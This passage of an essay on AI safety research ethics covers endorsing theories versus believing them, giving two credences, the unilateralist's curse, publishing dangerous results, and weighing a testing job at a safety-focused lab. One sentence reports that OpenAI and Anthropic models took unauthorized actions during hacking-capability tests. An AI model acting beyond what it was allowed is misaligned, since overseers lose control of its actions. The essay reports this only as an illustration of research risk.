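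Critics find endorsement spineless or insincere. Elizabeth Jackson objects that a philosopher could assert a view in a lecture and then admit over drinks to doubting it. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher replies that endorsement is tougher than belief because it can survive a loss of confidence. Fleisher also argues that it isn't deceptive, because researchers expect advocacy on controversial questions and don't simply take the speaker's word. Reports of experimental results are different because listeners rely on them.

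The reply about sincerity is weaker when the listeners aren't researchers. A government official who hears an interpretability researcher say that interpretability will expose deceptive models may take this as an expert's honest estimate.

### Giving two numbers

Researchers can avoid misleading people by reporting both their own impression of the evidence and their all-things-considered view, which also accounts for what other people think. Gregory Lewis recommended keeping both credences.

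Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, connects this distinction with two aims people have in forming beliefs. One is to believe whatever is most probably true on all the evidence, including the opinions of peers and authorities. The other is to base beliefs only on objective evidence and argument, even if that makes them less likely to be true. Everett holds that when a peer disagrees, the first aim calls for suspending belief and the second calls for keeping one's original belief. Someone who reports both numbers can pursue both aims.

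Someone can endorse a theory without having the impression that it is true. Ellie endorses the signaling theory even though her own reading of the evidence favors its rival. Similarly, an interpretability researcher might have an impression of 0.6 that a method will find hidden goals in the next generation of models, but an all-things-considered credence of 0.35. The researcher might still plan the next two years of work as if the method will succeed. They can share the 0.6 with colleagues, but should use 0.35 when managers ask whether a clean result means that a model is safe to release.

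The same applies to critics. A critic whose own impression is that a lab has a 0.2 chance of being net positive, but whose all-things-considered estimate is 0.4, can keep publishing the case against it. If a friend asks for career advice, though, the critic should mention the 0.4 estimate.

People who continue to work on a theory still have to take the other side seriously. *The rational inquirer* argues that people have a duty to double-check their conclusions when a peer disagrees. In *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) separates how to proceed with one's own inquiry from how to treat an opponent's, which one might tolerate, engage with or ignore. A lab employee could reasonably keep working on dangerous-capability tests and still owe a careful critic a proper answer.

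### Research that may itself do harm

If Ellie is wrong about the moths, she has lost some time but hurt nobody. Safety research can be more dangerous. A team might train a model to deceive people in order to study deception, or publish a technique that also helps others build more capable systems. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic models took unauthorized actions during tests of their hacking skills.

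The benefits of diverse research don't automatically justify such risks, because people other than the researchers might suffer. Cocchiaro and Trpin make this point about the pandemic. The dispute between Ferguson and Giesecke may have taught scientists a lot about two public health strategies, but several studies have found that stricter measures in Sweden would have significantly reduced the human toll. Scientists whose views affect policy therefore have to consider what will happen if they persist and are wrong.

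Fleisher likewise limits endorsement to inquiry, and holds that people should follow their beliefs and credences when betting, engineering or advising on public policy. Moral reasons can also rule out endorsing a theory altogether. This limit is hard to apply in AI safety, where one experiment can be both research and a danger to outsiders. A researcher can endorse the hypothesis that a certain kind of training produces hidden goals, but the decision to carry out that training on a powerful model should depend on the researcher's all-things-considered view of the risks.

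### The unilateralist's curse

Disagreement is especially dangerous when any one person can act for everyone. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a wealthy landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate a general problem, which works as follows:

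1. Five people can each carry out a project alone. It would in fact do harm, but none of them knows this.
2. All five want what is best for everyone, and each will go ahead only if they judge the project to be good.
3. Each has an independent 20 percent chance of misjudging it, and so an 80 percent chance of holding back.
4. The chance that all five hold back is 0.8⁵, or 33 percent.
5. Someone therefore goes ahead 67 percent of the time.

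If the five followed a majority vote, the project would go ahead only when at least three of them made the mistake. The chance of that is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or about 6 percent.

In general, if *N* people each have probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that someone acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. With ten people instead of five, that chance rises to 89 percent. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. The average of many independent estimates tends to be close to the truth, but the highest estimate tends to be too high, and more so in larger groups. When anyone can act alone, whether someone acts depends on the highest estimate. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, because the highest bidder is often the person who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

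The 67 percent depends on people making their mistakes independently. If all five had learned from the same essays and always made the same mistake, someone would go ahead only 20 percent of the time. But voting wouldn't help them, because the majority would be wrong just as often.

### Remedies for the curse

People deciding whether to act can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning. This may not be enough, since they may still disagree afterwards or may not know who the others are. Sometimes the information itself is dangerous, as when a scientist is deciding whether to tell anyone about a way to make a virus spread more easily.

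A person can also correct for the curse on their own, by considering what to believe if everyone else has decided against the project. Suppose the project was initially as likely to be good as bad, and each of the five people judges correctly 80 percent of the time. Someone who judges the project good has odds of 4 to 1 in its favor, or an 80 percent chance that it is good. But their decision changes the outcome only if the other four hold back. If four equally good judges have decided against the project, the odds are multiplied by (1/4)⁴ and fall to 1 to 64, or less than a 2 percent chance that it is good.

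This matters to a researcher who discovers a dangerous technique and finds nothing about it in the literature. Perhaps nobody else has thought of it, or perhaps several people have and all decided to keep quiet.

Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do such calculations well, so they also suggest that people defer to the group in what they do but keep their own beliefs ("comply in action, defy in thought"). Even a rule that only the tallest person may decide would cut the chance of a mistake from 67 percent to 20 percent. It would be more sensible to follow existing laws and customs that prevent people from acting alone, to hold a majority vote, or to imagine how such a vote would go.

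Biologists did something like this in 1974, when a large group of them agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They resumed the research after a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 produced guidelines for doing it safely.

### Objections to conformity

Bostrom and colleagues admit that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. One reply is that the vote should perhaps include outsiders, many of whom might have supported Ellsberg. Another is that people remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. And even if acting alone has done more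 good than harm, that may be because other pressures discouraged it too strongly and the unilateralist's curse partly corrected for them.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on LessWrong, argues that those pressures are still strong. People who defy a group can lose friends, funding and promotions, so a general rule in favor of conformity would mostly slow progress. Where caution is necessary, as with weapons, the post recommends arguing from the specific harm. One commenter added that the model of the curse assumes everyone is acting for the common good, whereas many of those who kept the Pentagon Papers secret had helped do the things the papers revealed. Similarly, if most of the people who could expose a danger at an AI company own shares in it, their silence is weaker evidence that exposing the danger would be a mistake.

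In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often prevent the harm. For example, a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, because many later tests exist to catch dangerous drugs. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three.

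Since then, the leading AI companies have written safety policies, and governments have set up institutes that test models. But these offer little protection against a single researcher who posts a dangerous technique online.

### When one person can block something good

The opposite of the curse occurs when a project needs everyone's consent, because one person can block it. If a good project needs the consent of five people, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly refusing, it will fail 67 percent of the time. In Norse mythology, the goddess of the underworld agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess doesn't, so he stays dead. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as a real example, because any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution.

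If four AI companies would agree to slow down only on condition that a fifth did too, the fifth could prevent the agreement by overestimating its downsides. The fifth company's leaders should ask why the other four reached the opposite view, much as a lone researcher should before publishing something dangerous. A reviewer who can block the publication of a useful safety result should do the same.

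### Which AI safety choices fit

Publishing a risky result fits the model closely, because one person can do it, it affects everyone, and nobody can take it back. Releasing a model's weights is similar. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) observes that developers can't undo a release if it turns out to cause serious harm. Anyone considering either step should first consult others and give weight to the judgment of those who have chosen not to take it.

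Founding a frontier lab also fits, though less closely. A few founders with enough money can start one even if most informed people think it will make the race worse. Polling only those able to found a lab would bias the vote, because people who thought it a bad idea never gathered the staff and money. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem for votes in general. But their model assumes that a project's value doesn't depend on who carries it out, and founders of safety-focused labs usually argue that it does, because they will be more careful than their rivals. That could be true, but the founders who most overestimate their own carefulness would believe it too.

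Taking a job that someone else would otherwise fill is different from publishing something alone. The lab will hire a tester whether or not a particular candidate accepts, so the work doesn't depend on finding one unusually optimistic person. A candidate who is more hopeful about the lab than most of their peers therefore has no reason to discount that hope as steeply as a lone publisher should.

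A new employee at an AI lab should give very little weight to their coworkers' approval of the lab, since 80,000 Hours warns that the staff are "selected for their belief in the company's decisions."

### A job offer from a safety-focused lab

Suppose a safety-focused lab offers an engineer a job testing models for dangerous capabilities. The engineer's best-informed friends are split over whether the lab is net positive, and after listening to them the engineer puts the probability that it is at 0.5.

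Carlsmith thought Anthropic was net positive in expectation, but he wrote that this was "not a decisive crux" for whether he should work there. A rough example shows why it might not be. If the lab will do either 1,000 units of good or 1,000 units of harm, and one more engineer adds one part in 2,000 to whatever it does, the engineer's share is half a unit of good or harm. With a credence of 0.5 in each outcome, that share averages zero. If the engineer's tests themselves do 0.2 units of good in expectation, accepting the job is better than doing nothing.

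Whether the lab is net positive still matters. If the engineer's credence that it is fell to 0.25, their share of the lab's effect would average −0.25, which outweighs the good the tests do. The break-even credence is 0.3. It rises to 0.6 if the engineer could instead do 0.3 units of good at an independent testing organization, so at 0.5 they should choose that job. These figures are invented, but an engineer who tries to estimate real ones will learn which of them the decision depends on.

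A person could also turn down a job at a lab because they doubt that the specific role would help, even if they don't think the lab does harm. Carlsmith went to Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He considered the objection that most of the danger comes from AIs that disobey such documents, so a better one wouldn't help much. He gave this some weight but still thought the work was worth trying, partly because even an obedient AI could be dangerous if its instructions were badly chosen.

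Another objection, close to Remmelt's charge of safety-washing, is that worried staff lend the lab support just by working there. Carlsmith grants that some of this support may be inevitable, and says he published his reasons for joining partly so that people could see how far his approval went. He wrote that Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important role in human extinction or disempowerment, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

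Few engineers have an audience for an essay like that. They can at least be honest with friends and job candidates, and agree with the lab on what they may say in public before they sign a contract. Carlsmith agreed to get approval for writing about his work at Anthropic, but is otherwise free to publish as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. If the engineer thinks that joining would still lend the lab undeserved trust, and puts that harm at 0.1 units, the break-even credence rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

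### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress toward transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. Its main guide, last substantially revised in 2024, favors jobs in safety research, information security, governance, and the design of policies for releasing models safely. It advises against most other roles, including engineering work on more powerful models, sales, fundraising and communications, unless the candidate has great confidence in the company's leaders. The engineer's testing job is the kind it recommends.

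80,000 Hours thinks these jobs suit people who understand the risks well, question the effects of their own work, resist social pressure and can afford to leave. It recommends judging a company by actions that require sacrifice instead of by its statements, and keeping friends whose incomes don't depend on the company's success. For people who would rather work outside these companies, it suggests government institutes, think tanks, universities and nonprofit testing organizations such as METR and Apollo Research.

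80,000 Hours' newer page *What should you do next?* urges people already at frontier companies to use their influence soon, because it may not last. It cites OpenAI employees whose complaints about the company's political activities led to clarifications and commitments. It also mentions people who used their experience elsewhere, such as Jade Leung, who went from OpenAI to become chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute.

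These examples show that some employees have had influence, but not how often people try and fail. Critics of the labs doubt that a new employee would have much influence. Companies may let only senior staff see their most sensitive information, and an employee can usually blow the whistle only once. The critics also worry that such career advice draws conscientious people away from universities and governments, where they could judge the companies independently. The engineer should therefore value the job mainly for the testing and treat any influence as a bonus, as 80,000 Hours also recommends.

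### Choices both sides could accept

Some jobs look good whichever side is right about the lab, such as protecting its models from theft. Supporters want to keep the models away from careless rivals, and many critics agree because a stolen model could add another competitor to the race. Testing by people outside the lab also appeals to both sides, since it gives supporters evidence to cite and critics a chance to find what the lab missed. A critic who thinks the lab will use any test result as an excuse for a release would still object.

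People on both sides could also study the factual questions that divide them, such as how often test results delay a release or how rivals respond to a new model. An employee and a critic could agree on the method before either knows the answer. Both sides could support outside review before anyone publishes a dangerous technique, because reviewers can compare several people's judgments instead of relying on the most optimistic one.

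### Deciding in advance when to leave

If the engineer accepts the offer, judging the lab impartially will become harder. Pay packages often reward people for staying, and people tend to pick up their coworkers' opinions. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. The engineer should therefore write down, before starting, what would justify leaving.

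A useful condition for leaving is something the engineer could observe and that is much more likely at a harmful lab than at a helpful one. Suppose the engineer thinks a harmful lab's managers would be four times as likely to release a model against the testers' advice without explaining why. If that happens, a credence of 0.5 that the lab is helpful should fall to 0.2, below the break-even point of 0.4. "I'll leave if the lab stops caring about safety" is a poor condition, because an employee who wants to stay can always find some sign that the lab still cares.

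Other conditions could concern the job itself. The engineer might decide to leave if managers move them to work on making models more capable, or if after 18 months no test result has changed any of the company's plans. A fixed date for reviewing the decision helps because a company may get worse gradually, with no single step that seems bad enough to quit over. Someone who turns the offer down could also decide to reconsider if the lab gives outside testers the power to delay a release.

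Setting conditions for leaving a job is of little use to someone who can't afford to leave. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable leaving Anthropic or seeing its shares lose value. He also wrote in advance that he would have a strong reason to leave if the job kept him from doing roughly the public writing he wanted to do.

But he declined to promise that his views would never move closer to his new colleagues' views, since he might learn they were right. The engineer may also come to think one of the conditions was a mistake. Before dropping it, they should explain what they have learned to a friend outside the company who doubted the lab from the start, and see whether the friend finds it convincing.
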